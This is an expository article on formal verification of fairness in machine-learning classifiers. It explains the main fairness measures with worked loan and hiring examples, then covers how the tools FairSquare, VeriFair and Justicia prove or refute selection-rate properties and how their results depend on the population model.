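# Formal proofs of fairness for machine-learning models: what they certify and what they leave out

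## What a fairness proof claims

Fairness verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained machine-learning model treats groups or individuals alike in some precisely defined sense. It is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs instead of testing them on examples. Engineers have long used formal verification to rule out faults such as division by zero. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) proposed applying it to discrimination by defining what fairness requires of a program that makes decisions about people, then proving that the program meets or fails that requirement.

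Most of this work concerns classifiers, which are trained models that give each person a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a job. A classifier's inputs are facts about the person, called features, and its rule for turning them into a decision comes from fitting the model to past records. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which discrimination is prohibited or suspect. No formula determines which attributes are protected. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, take the list as given, and the rest of the field does much the same.

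Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs does not guarantee fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach ineffective because other features often predict the deleted attribute. Fairness therefore has to be judged by the model's decisions, and there are two quite different ways to do this.

### Measuring and proving

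The usual way to measure a classifier's fairness is to run it on a test set, a batch of records held back from training, and count the outcomes each group receives. The count is exact for the people in the test set but only an estimate for everyone else. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) defines its measure on a data set in this way, and notes that the measure does not account for a broader population or statistical significance.

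An auditor can also search for violations, for instance by generating pairs of near-identical applicants until the two applicants in a pair get different answers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates this kind of auditing from verification, which aims to prove that no violation exists within a stated domain. An audit can find a concrete violation, but if it finds none, one may still exist. With ten features of ten possible values each, there are ten billion possible applicants, and a search that tries a million of them has covered one in ten thousand. A proof has to cover them all, which it does by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once.

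When verification reaches an answer, it produces either a proof or a counterexample. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that traditional techniques return only a single counterexample, which is enough to refute the property but doesn't show how common such cases are.

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) defines formal verification as any rigorous mathematical method that applies logical reasoning to a system's behaviour and gives theoretical guarantees against specified formal properties. A verifier therefore proves only the specified properties, under the stated assumptions, and for fairness, choosing both requires judgement.

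### The three inputs

Program verifiers traditionally work with a precondition, a program and a postcondition. The precondition describes the inputs the program may receive, and the postcondition describes what must then be true of the outputs. Albarghouthi and colleagues applied this scheme to fairness. The program is the classifier, the postcondition is the fairness property, and the precondition is a population model, meaning a probability distribution over the people the program will classify. The population model might specify that half of them are women, or that their ages follow a bell curve with a mean of 18.

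In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) give an example small enough to work through by hand, a program that offers a job to anyone whose college ranks in the top five or who has more than five years' experience. It rejects everyone else and does not take sex as an input. In the population model, half the applicants are men. College rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10 for both men and women. Experience is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 years and a mean of 15 years for men and 10 for women. The property to be verified is that women receive offers at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men.

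We can calculate from tables of the normal distribution that about 97.8% of the men in this population and about 84.5% of the women get an offer. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86, so the property holds.

If women applicants average 8 years' experience instead of 10, the same program's hiring rate for women drops to about 73%, the ratio drops to 0.75, and the property fails. It also fails if the population stays as it was but the required ratio rises from 80% to 90%. The hiring program is therefore neither fair nor unfair on its own. A verifier's result of "fair" means that a specific property holds of a specific program under a specific precondition, and changing any of the three can change the result.

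A fairness proof may use a population model even when a file of real applicants is available. Albarghouthi and colleagues grant that a concrete data set makes the problem simpler, but it leaves open whether the data represent the population. Ghosh, in *Fairness Verification in Machine Learning*, likewise presents verification against a distribution as a way to get beyond a finite sample. The population model may also be unrepresentative, but it is at least written down for others to inspect.

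### The measures

The postcondition can be any of several measures. Let D = 1 stand for a favourable decision, Y = 1 for a person who truly has the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, and G for the person's group. The selection rate of group a is the probability that a member receives a favourable decision, Pr(D = 1 | G = a), and its base rate is Pr(Y = 1 | G = a).

Take 300 invented loan applicants, 200 in group A and 100 in group B:

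| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 90 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Loan refused | 30 | 60 | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The base rates are 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Chouldechova (2017) observes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the usual group measures are all constraints on the numbers in a table like this.

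**Statistical parity** requires equal selection rates. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) writes it as a difference with a tolerance ε:

|Pr(D = 1 | G = a) − Pr(D = 1 | G = b)| ≤ ε

Group A's selection rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%, and group B's is 45%. The difference is ten percentage points, so the classifier fails at a tolerance of five.

**The selection-rate ratio** compares the same two numbers by division, the lowest group rate over the highest:

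min Pr(D = 1 | G = g) / max Pr(D = 1 | G = g) ≥ 0.8

In this example the ratio is 45/55, or 0.82, so the classifier passes. The 80% threshold comes from US employment guidelines, where it serves as an initial screening tool, according to *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025). It is still in everyday use. For example, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) treats any ratio below 0.80 as a failure. Technical papers usually call the ratio "disparate impact". *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) rejects that name, arguing that computing the ratio does not establish what a court means by the term.

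When selection rates are low, the difference between two groups' rates can be small even though their ratio is far from 1. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5. Some papers also use a one-sided ratio in which the minority's rate is always the numerator, so a classifier that favours the minority passes however large the disparity.

The table also shows how a measurement differs from a proof. If these 300 people are the whole population, the ratio is 0.82, with no sampling uncertainty. If they are a random sample from a larger population, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.64 to 1.05. That range includes both a clear failure and group B doing slightly better than group A.

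*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) showed that a classifier can satisfy statistical parity while treating individuals in a blatantly unfair way. For example, a lender could approve the same share of each group but choose good credit risks in one and bad risks in the other. Hardt and colleagues add that statistical parity can rule out a perfect prediction. A lender who knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to them, would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B in the table, for a ratio of 0.67.

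**Equalized odds** is their alternative. It requires the groups to have equal selection rates among people with the same true outcome:

Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y = 1, this means the true positive rate (the share of good borrowers who get a loan) is equal across groups. When y = 0, the same holds for the false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get a loan). The classifier in the table satisfies both conditions. It approves 75% of good borrowers in each group (90 of 120, and 30 of 40) and 25% of defaulters (20 of 80, and 15 of 60). A weaker version, called equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

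**Predictive parity** turns the question round and starts from the decision. Of the people who received a loan, the same share should repay in each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

In group A, 90 of the 110 borrowers (82%) repay, compared with 30 of 45 (67%) in group B, so predictive parity fails. Chouldechova proved that an imperfect classifier cannot meet both conditions when base rates differ, so the conflict is not specific to these invented numbers.

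So the same classifier, on the same population, passes the 80% threshold and equalized odds but fails predictive parity and a strict form of statistical parity. Correct proofs could support calling it fair or unfair, depending on the measure. The measures also require different information in the population model. Selection rates require only a distribution over features and groups. Equalized odds and predictive parity also require the true outcomes, and nobody observes whether people who were refused a loan would have repaid it.

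**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues start from a number d(x, y), which expresses how different persons x and y are for the task at hand. They let the classifier M be partly random, so that each person has some probability of a favourable decision, and require that for every pair

distance(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes-or-no decision, the distance on the left can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart under d, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose d or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they described access to a suitable measure as one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

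Verification researchers tend to ask for something more modest. The 2026 survey describes a common local version, in which the model's output may vary by no more than τ between any two people within a distance ε of each other. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an even narrower form as typical: the prediction must stay the same when only the protected attributes change. This form is easy to overrate. The hiring program above satisfies it automatically because sex is not among its inputs, even with the population in which women get offers at three-quarters of the rate for men.

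Individual fairness over all inputs has a large practical advantage because the precondition only needs a range of admissible values for each feature, without a population model of how common each kind of applicant is. The advantage disappears if the property itself is a probability. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) defines individual fairness as similar people getting the same outcome with probability above 1 − ε, so a proof needs a population model again.

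**Causal fairness**, in the form Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, requires the decision about a person to have the same probability distribution as it would if that person had belonged to a different group. This counterfactual also changes everything that group membership causes.

### Sound, complete, and almost certainly sound

A certificate is a verifier's result that a stated fairness property holds under stated assumptions. How much trust it deserves depends first on the verifier.

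A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that is false under its assumptions. It is complete if it can settle every case within its scope, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that never certified anything would be sound. Completeness can be useless in practice if the verifier takes too long to finish. Some exact methods for neural networks are both sound and complete, but according to the 2026 survey they reach their limits at networks with a few thousand artificial neurons of a common type, and a large gap remains between the networks that researchers can fully verify and those that companies deploy.

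Many tools therefore give up completeness but keep soundness by computing an outer bound on the model's possible outputs. Suppose a lender approves any score above 0.5, and the scores for a set of similar applicants actually lie between 0.52 and 0.60. A verifier that computes bounds of 0.51 to 0.65 can certify that all of them get the loan. If its bounds are looser, from 0.45 to 0.70, the result is inconclusive. The verifier then issues no certificate even though the property is true, but it does not certify anything false.

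Group fairness can also be verified with a small, chosen probability of error. A population model can be a program that generates as many artificial applicants as needed, whereas a test set is finite. Bastani and colleagues use this unlimited supply to define a verifier that is sound with high probability. It keeps sampling until the chance that its answer is wrong falls below a limit Δ, which the user sets in advance. They ran it with Δ set to one in ten billion. This guarantee is weaker than a proof that cannot be wrong, but at that level the difference hardly matters. Any method that works by narrowing down an estimate may never stop if the true ratio is exactly on the threshold, because no amount of narrowing will settle whether the ratio meets it.

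Δ bounds only the error from the verifier's own random draws. No choice of Δ protects against distribution shift, which is a difference between the population assumed or sampled and the one the model is used on. In the hiring example, a verifier working from the first population model would certify the program with a one-in-ten-billion chance of a mistake. If the women who actually apply average 8 years' experience instead of 10, the certificate is still correct about the population model, but the program fails the 80% threshold in use.

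Researchers take four main positions on what to do with such results. Some would prove group fairness for a stated population, and Albarghouthi and colleagues imagined in 2016 that a government agency might publish the population model, perhaps from census data. Others would prove individual fairness over all inputs, which requires no population model. The verifier *NNV3* (2026) certifies individual and counterfactual fairness but does not yet certify group fairness. A third group would sample and monitor models instead of proving anything in advance, though Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that when their own tool is used online, an unfair model may be in service for some time before anyone detects it. A fourth group doubts that a proof about a model addresses discrimination at all. They can cite Chouldechova, who points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept and that an instrument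 meeting a statistical criterion may still do disproportionate harm, depending on how and where people use it.

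## Proving equal selection rates in a stated population: FairSquare and VeriFair

A dataset of past applicants may not represent the population, and an employer that wants a good result can look for a dataset that produces one. In 2016, Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed that a government agency instead publish one population model, and that any organisation using an algorithm for consequential decisions such as hiring have to quantify the algorithm's fairness against that model.

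Every employer would then face the same test, and a regulator could compare their results. Each result would cover the whole distribution, including combinations of features too rare to appear in a few thousand records. When the population changed, the agency could issue a new model of it, and employers would repeat the verification.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) repeated the proposal in *FairSquare* and presented a tool of the same name to carry it out. They wanted the tool to prove that a model meets, or fails to meet, any of several definitions of fairness. They took no side on which definition is right, and left the choice of definition and population to whoever has the authority to make it.

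### A hiring program as a volume

Their main example is a small hiring program that uses an applicant's college rank (lower is better) and years of experience, but not ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. A graduate of the 20th-ranked college therefore needs more than 15 years of experience.

The population model is a short program that generates applicants. It draws an ethnicity score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and classes anyone who scores above 10, about 16% of the population, as a minority applicant. It draws college rank with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and experience with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. It then adds 5 to the college rank of every minority applicant, so that they tend to come from lower-ranked colleges. The property to prove is that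 the hiring program hires minority applicants at more than 90% of the rate for everyone else.

FairSquare begins by translating the two programs into logical formulas about the three random draws: e for ethnicity, c for college rank and y for experience. An applicant is outside the minority and gets the job when

e ≤ 10 and (c ≤ 5 or y − c > −5)

For a minority applicant, the formula has to include the extra 5:

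e > 10 and (c + 5 ≤ 5 or y − (c + 5) > −5)

Each formula describes a region in three-dimensional space, in which every possible applicant is a point. The probability of generating an applicant of that kind is the volume of the region, with each part weighted by how likely the draws there are:

Pr(hired and not minority) = ∫ p(e) p(c) p(y) de dc dy, taken over the region

One face of the region is slanted because more experience makes up for a worse college, and in general no method computes the integral over such a region exactly. But the draws are independent, so the probability of a box with sides parallel to the axes is the product of three one-dimensional probabilities, which are easy to look up.

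FairSquare therefore fills the region with boxes using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic and, if so, supplies values that do. The solver finds six numbers, a lower and an upper edge in each dimension, that define a box in which every point satisfies the formula. FairSquare adds the box's weight to a running total, adds a constraint that prevents later boxes from overlapping it, and repeats the search.

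Two boxes already give a usable lower bound. One contains all non-minority applicants from top-five colleges and has a weight of 0.841 × 0.023, or 0.019. The other contains non-minority applicants with a college rank between 5 and 15 and more than 10 years' experience, and has a weight of 0.841 × 0.136 × 0.5, or 0.057. The weights add up to 0.076, so at least 7.6% of all applicants are non-minority applicants who get the job.

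For an upper bound, FairSquare looks for boxes outside the region. All minority applicants form one such box, with a weight of 0.159. Non-minority applicants with a college rank above 20 and less than 15 years' experience form another, with a weight of 0.489. Together these boxes exclude 64.8% of the population, so at most 35.2% can lie inside the region. The true figure is about 15.6%. Further boxes form a staircase along the region's slanted face and bring both bounds closer to the true figure.

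The tool brackets the other probabilities in the same way and combines them into a bracket for the ratio. It stops as soon as the whole bracket lies on one side of 0.9. Here the bracket falls below 0.9, which proves the program unfair. Calculated from tables of the normal distribution, the hiring rates are about 9% for the minority and 19% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.48. The program never reads ethnicity, but it relies on college rank, which the population model links to ethnicity.

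Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the program to count each year of experience five times, and FairSquare proved the new version fair. The selection rates are now about 82% for minority applicants and 87% for non-minority applicants, a ratio of 0.95. But besides shifting weight from college to experience, the change raised the share of all applicants who get the job from 17% to 86%, and a required ratio is much easier to meet when almost everyone is hired. If the employer kept the new scoring but raised the cut-off to hire 19% of non-minority applicants, as before, the minority rate would be about 13% and the ratio 0.72, which fails. The proof is correct, but it covers a program that an employer with a fixed number of vacancies could not use.

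The boxes also serve as evidence that an outside party can check without trusting the employer or FairSquare. As Albarghouthi and colleagues pointed out in 2016, the checker can compute the volumes of the listed boxes and confirm that each box lies in the correct region. Checking one box is much easier than finding a good set of them, but it requires the program's code, which defines the region.

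### Why the bounds close, and why it can take so long

Each new box raises the lower bound, and the bound can never exceed the true value, because the boxes lie inside the region and do not overlap. This makes the method sound, but the bound may still converge to a number below the true value. A solver that can return any box might keep returning very thin ones, or ones so far out in the tails that almost no applicant falls in them.

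FairSquare prevents this by setting a minimum size for each new box. It approximates each bell curve with a few flat steps, which are simple enough for the solver to handle, and requires the box to cover at least a minimum area under the steps in every dimension. This minimum starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor only when no box that large remains.

Suppose the tool never covered some part of the region. That part would contain a box of a certain size. Only a finite number of non-overlapping boxes of any given size fit under the steps, so the tool must eventually run out of larger ones. The minimum would then fall below the size of the missed box, and the solver would have to return that box or one overlapping it, which contradicts the assumption. Albarghouthi and colleagues use this argument to prove that the lower bound rises to the exact value wherever the steps are above zero, and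 they cover the rest of the space with further sets of steps. The steps only guide the search, while the weights come from the true curves, so a poor approximation slows the search but never makes the answer wrong.

The method is therefore complete as well as sound, provided the true ratio is not exactly on the threshold. But a complete method may take any amount of time to finish, and computing volumes is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that asks how many solutions a puzzle has when any single solution is easy to check. No known method solves #P-hard problems quickly as they grow.

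Computing volume exactly is #P-hard because a fast method for doing it could also solve a hard counting problem. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. If a flat cut slices the cube, the exact formula for the volume on one side contains a term for every corner on that side. With a fast way to compute such volumes, one could move the cut slightly, see how the volume changes and, with some care, work out how many corners lie exactly on the cut. Counting those corners is the same as counting how many subsets of n given numbers add up to a given total, which is a standard #P-hard problem.

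Even simple models can pose this difficulty. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a cut-off, makes this kind of cut when its features are independent and evenly spread. FairSquare needs only bounds, but they must be certain, and the number of boxes required to fill a slanted region to a given precision can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Thirty-nine problems

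To test the tool, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 classifiers on a widely used set of census income records. Four are decision trees with between 4 and 44 conditions, four are linear classifiers with three to six features, and three are neural networks with one or two hidden units. They also made versions of one tree and one linear classifier adjusted to favour women. Each classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the researchers imagined an employer using the predictions to set salaries. A classifier counts as fair if women receive the high salary at more than 85% of the rate for men.

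They paired each of the 13 programs with three population models, all inferred from the same income data. The first treats every feature as independent of the others. The second is a Bayesian network, in which some features depend on others (capital gains depend on sex, for example). The third adds a rule to this network that nobody's age is lower than their years of education. FairSquare had 900 seconds for each problem.

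| Classifier | Independent features | Bayesian network | Network with age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with 4, 16 and 44 conditions | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Tree with 14 conditions | fair | fair | fair |
| Linear, 3 and 4 features | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Linear, 5 features | fair | unfair | unsettled |
| Linear, 6 features | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| Neural networks with 2 inputs (two of them) | fair | fair | fair |
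| Neural network with 3 inputs | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| Adjusted tree and adjusted linear classifier | fair | fair | fair |

FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. The paper is inconsistent about one of them, the 44-condition tree with the plain Bayesian network. The text describes it as unsettled, with a ratio between 0.70 and 0.88, but the results table lists a proof of unfairness. The total of 32 includes that proof, and other researchers who later ran FairSquare got the same result.

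Six of the 11 learned classifiers changed from fair to unfair when the population model allowed features to depend on sex. One of them, the linear classifier with four features, is simple enough to check by hand, using code that Albarghouthi and colleagues printed in a preprint. It gives nearly all its weight to capital gains and in effect predicts a high income for anyone whose gains exceed about $3,840. With independent features, men and women have the same distribution of gains, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is practically 1. In the Bayesian network, women's gains average $568 and men's $1,329. About 25% of women and 38% of men then exceed the cut-off, for a ratio of 0.66.

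Passing under the model with independent features shows little, because any program that ignores sex must pass. Albarghouthi and colleagues included that model as a baseline. The Bayesian networks are more informative but still crude. They draw capital gains from bell curves so wide that more than 40% of people have negative gains, even though losses are a separate feature.

The three learned classifiers that FairSquare proved fair in every population were right on only 65% to 71% of the training records, while all of those it proved unfair in some population scored at least 79%. About three-quarters of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted a low income would have been more accurate than any of the three. FairSquare also proved the two adjusted programs fair in every population, and they lost only one to three percentage points of accuracy, but they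 did so by treating men and women with identical records differently.

The cases FairSquare could not settle reflect the shape of the classifiers' boundaries. A decision tree that compares one feature at a time with a constant has regions already made of boxes. Linear classifiers and neural networks weigh several features together, so their regions have slanted faces. The network FairSquare could not settle had three inputs and two hidden units, which was tiny even by the standards of 2017. With independent features, the tool narrowed the network's ratio only to between 0.03 and 674.7 in 900 seconds. With the age rule added, it used all its time on preliminary algebra and never started looking for boxes. It came no closer to settling the linear classifier with six features.

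FairSquare did better than two earlier tools that could analyse the same programs. With the plain Bayesian network, it settled 11 of the 13 problems, while the other two tools settled three each, all of them decision trees. However, FairSquare failed on the test programs of one of these tools. Some of those programs have thousands of possible execution paths.

### VeriFair: sampling until the answer is clear

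Bastani and colleagues gave up certainty for speed in their tool, VeriFair. It repeatedly generates a person from the population model, runs the classifier on that person and records the decision, without examining the inside of either model. The share of favourable decisions in each group estimates that group's selection rate. The difficulty is knowing when the estimates are good enough.

A concentration inequality bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Under the standard one, Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n yes-or-no samples is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), provided n is fixed in advance. VeriFair cannot fix n in advance because the number of samples it needs depends on how close the true ratio is to the threshold, which is unknown. It also cannot apply Hoeffding's inequality after every sample and stop when the result looks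 clear, because each check is another chance to be wrong and the total probability of error can exceed the bound for a single check.

An adaptive concentration inequality stays valid whenever the sampling stops. VeriFair uses this one:

ε = √( [ (3/5) ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) ln(24/δ) ] / n )

Here δ is the permitted probability that the true rate lies more than ε from the estimate. VeriFair splits its total error allowance Δ equally between the two groups' rates, so if Δ is 10⁻¹⁰, δ is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for each. After 10,000 samples from a group, ε is 0.042. Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.035 for the same n and δ, so being able to stop at any time makes ε only about 20% larger.

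Very high confidence also takes relatively few extra samples, because the number needed depends on Δ, the allowed probability of error, only through its logarithm. For the same ε, cutting Δ from one in 20 to one in ten billion takes less than three times as many samples.

VeriFair computes the lowest and highest ratio that the intervals for the two selection rates allow, and stops when both fall on the same side of the threshold. For FairSquare's original hiring program, which has a true ratio of 0.48, this would take about 11,000 sampled applicants from each group at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, it would take well over four million from each group, because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true ratio and the threshold.

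Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair stops with probability 1 unless the true ratio exactly equals the threshold or the comparison group's selection rate is zero. They consider an exact tie unlikely in practice and point out that FairSquare would not finish in that case either.

Bastani and colleagues ran both tools on the 39 problems, with Δ set to 10⁻¹⁰. VeriFair settled all of them, each in under 200 seconds. FairSquare, on the same machine, left four unsettled, and the two tools agreed wherever both finished. VeriFair was faster on 30 problems. FairSquare was faster on the other nine, eight of which had independent features, where the geometry is simplest. Its largest lead was on the 14-condition tree, which took FairSquare 4.1 seconds and VeriFair 120.4. VeriFair spends its time running the classifier and the population model, so it speeds up when they run faster. After Bastani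 and colleagues rewrote that problem from Python in C++, VeriFair needed 0.40 seconds.

VeriFair also provides the verdicts missing from the table. The neural network with three inputs is fair in all three populations. The linear classifier with six features is fair only when the features are independent. With this result, the verdict depends on the population for seven of the 11 learned classifiers.

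VeriFair can check other properties, and Bastani and colleagues tried a causal one that discounts any effect sex has on decisions through years of education. In the population with the age rule, the 44-condition tree and the six-feature linear classifier both passed this test but failed the selection-rate test. These results do not show that education explains the gap between men and women, because the causal property limits the difference between two rates, which is always a looser test than limiting their ratio at the same tolerance.

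VeriFair uses sampling and produces no boxes to inspect, so an outsider who wanted to check its result would have to repeat the run with fresh random draws. They could do this without reading the classifier's code, as long as they could run it.

### A classifier with millions of parameters

VeriFair only runs the models, so their internal complexity affects verification only by making them slower to run. To demonstrate this, Bastani and colleagues used a neural network that reads a drawing as a sequence of pen strokes and decides whether it shows a dog. The population model consists of two generative neural networks that produce sketches of dogs, one trained on drawings from the United States and the other on drawings from elsewhere. The classifier and population model together have about 16 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 37 in the largest neural-network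 problem in FairSquare's collection.

The property was equal opportunity, which here means that the classifier must recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn inside it. The classifier fails, with a true ratio of about 0.59. With Δ set to 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair took 606 seconds and used 28,000 sketches. The paper's introduction gives 697 seconds, but the results section gives 606, which fits a later remark that the run took about ten minutes.

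Bastani and colleagues also used this classifier to test VeriFair with required ratios close to the true one, relaxing Δ to 10⁻⁵. When they lowered the required ratio to 0.60, just above the true value, VeriFair took 84 hours to find the classifier unfair. At 0.59, it had no answer after 96 hours, and they stopped it.

The experiment is good evidence that sampling scales to large networks, but weaker evidence about how this classifier treats people, because the verdict applies to sketches that the generative networks produce. If the network trained on foreign drawings generated worse sketches of dogs, the classifier would miss more of those sketches even if it recognized real drawings from every country equally well.

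Sampling also becomes slow when a group is small. To sample from one group, VeriFair generates people at random and discards those outside the group. In the 39 problems it kept about one in five. Bastani and colleagues note that the property extends easily to several minority groups, by requiring an adequate ratio for each. But if a group makes up one person in a thousand, the tool discards 999 of every 1,000 people it generates. In later comparisons with newer verifiers, both VeriFair and FairSquare did badly.

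## Compound groups and correlated features: Justicia and FVGM

FairSquare and VeriFair compare one group with everyone else, which can miss a disparity that affects people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from white men, white women, black men and black women. It approves 60% of the white women and black men, but 40% of the white men and black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, black applicants and white applicants alike. The lender passes a test by sex and a test by race, but the selection-rate ratio across the four groups is 0.67.

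A group defined by several protected attributes together, such as black women, is a compound group. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 of them, and every further attribute doubles the number. An auditor could run a verifier once for each group, but would soon run out of time. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020), in *Justicia*, presented a tool of the same name that can search for the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates without listing them all. (Their paper calls the selection rate "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of favourable predictions that are right.)

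### Chance and choice in one formula

Solving an ordinary satisfiability problem means deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Solving a stochastic satisfiability problem means computing the probability that the formula is true when chance sets some of the values. For each variable, the solver finds this probability with the variable set to true and with it set to false, then combines the two results according to the variable's quantifier. For a random variable, which is true with a given probability p, it takes the average weighted by p and 1 − p. For an "exists" variable it takes the larger result, and for a "for all" variable the smaller.

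Justicia treats the applicant's ordinary features as random variables and the protected attributes as "exists" variables. The result is the selection rate of the most favoured compound group, and the values chosen for the protected attributes identify that group. Changing "exists" to "for all" gives the selection rate of the least favoured group.

To compute a group's selection rate, the quantifier that chooses the group has to come before the quantifier over the random features. Suppose a rule accepts men who own a car and women who don't, and half of each sex own one. If sex is chosen first, the solver fixes one sex and averages over car ownership, which gives 50% for either sex. If car ownership comes first, the choice of sex can depend on it, so the solver can always choose the sex the rule accepts. The result is then 100%, which is neither sex's selection rate.

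In practice, Ghosh and colleagues avoided the quantifier "for all" because they had better solvers for "exists". They searched for the group with the highest probability of refusal and subtracted that probability from 1 to get the lowest probability of approval.

### Turning a classifier into a formula

Justicia needs the classifier written as clauses joined by "and", where each clause consists of true-or-false conditions joined by "or". The paper's main example is a decision tree that decides who can get health insurance. It first checks whether a person's fitness score is at least 0.61 (condition F). Fit people get insurance if their income, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.29 (condition I), and everyone else needs an income of at least 0.69 (condition J).

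The tree refuses people in two ways. They can be fit with an income below 0.29 (F and not I), or unfit with an income below 0.69 (not F and not J). An applicant who avoids both gets insurance, so the formula is

(not F or I) and (F or J)

Any decision tree converts this way without loss, but one feature may become several dependent variables. Here J cannot be true unless I is, because an income above 0.69 is also above 0.29. Treating them as independent allows impossible combinations of values into the population, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding a constraint to exclude them. In this tree the error is harmless because no applicant faces both income tests.

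The conversion is less exact for linear classifiers. Justicia divides each continuous feature into intervals, creates a variable for each interval, and gives everyone in an interval the same average value. It then rounds the weights to integers and translates the resulting inequality into clauses, which usually requires extra variables and produces a large formula. The user can shrink the formula by dropping features with small weights. Justicia's result therefore applies to an approximation of the classifier that may decide differently from the original for people near the cut-off.

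### One tree, two answers

The insurance tree doesn't use age, but fitness and income both depend on it. Ghosh and colleagues give these probabilities for people under 40, for people of 40 and over, and for the two groups pooled:

| | F | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 40 and over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Pooled | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

A person gets insurance by being fit and passing the lower income test, or by being unfit and passing the higher one. If fitness and income are independent within each age group, the selection rate is

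Pr(F) × Pr(I) + (1 − Pr(F)) × Pr(J)

The selection rate for the younger group is 0.82 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.01, or 0.72. For the older group it is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.18, or 0.19, though the paper gives 0.18. The ratio of the two rates is 0.26, far below the 80% threshold.

With the pooled probabilities, the rate is 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09, or 0.43. Since the tree does not use age, the calculation is the same for both groups, and the ratio is 1. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but pooling leaves out the fact that older people tend to be less fit.

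This helps explain the results of the paper's accuracy test, which used the same tree. The exact ratio was 0.26. Justicia returned 0.25, while FairSquare and VeriFair both returned 0.99. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that Justicia is significantly more accurate than the other two.

A ratio of 0.99 is almost exactly what the pooled probabilities give. However, both older tools can handle features that depend on group, as they did on the test problems of Albarghouthi and colleagues. They also use entirely different methods, so they would be unlikely to make the same large error on a tree with three conditions. The most likely explanation is that both received a population in which fitness and income did not depend on age. This is an inference, because Ghosh and colleagues do not describe the population models they gave the other tools.

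AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a toolkit that measures fairness by counting outcomes in a data set, also returned 0.25, so Justicia did no better than counting on this example.

### What the fast search leaves out

The solver can skip groups because membership of a group may satisfy some clauses on its own. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the search by adding sex to the insurance rule:

(not F or I or male) and (F or J)

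A man satisfies the first clause whatever his fitness and income, so only the second depends on chance, whereas both do for a woman. Anyone who satisfies both clauses also satisfies the second, so women cannot have a higher selection rate than men, and a solver that has already calculated the men's rate can rule out women as the most favoured group. With many protected attributes, one such comparison can eliminate a large number of groups. But this doesn't always speed up the search, which in the worst case remains hard even if any single group's rate can be calculated quickly.

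The shortcut also assumes that F, I and J are equally probable in every group. If women were much fitter than men, they could have the higher selection rate despite having two clauses to satisfy. The fast search in Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses pooled probabilities, while their slower method goes through the groups one at a time and uses each group's own probabilities.

With pooled probabilities, men's selection rate is 0.46 and women's is 0.43. The search reports men under 40 as the most favoured group and women under 40 as the least favoured, although the choice of age is arbitrary because the rule does not mention it. The picture changes if each age group has its own probabilities, the same for both sexes:

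| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 82% | 19% |
| Women | 72% | 19% |

Women under 40 have the second-highest selection rate, but the search picked them as the least favoured group. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.23, whereas the search would give 0.94.

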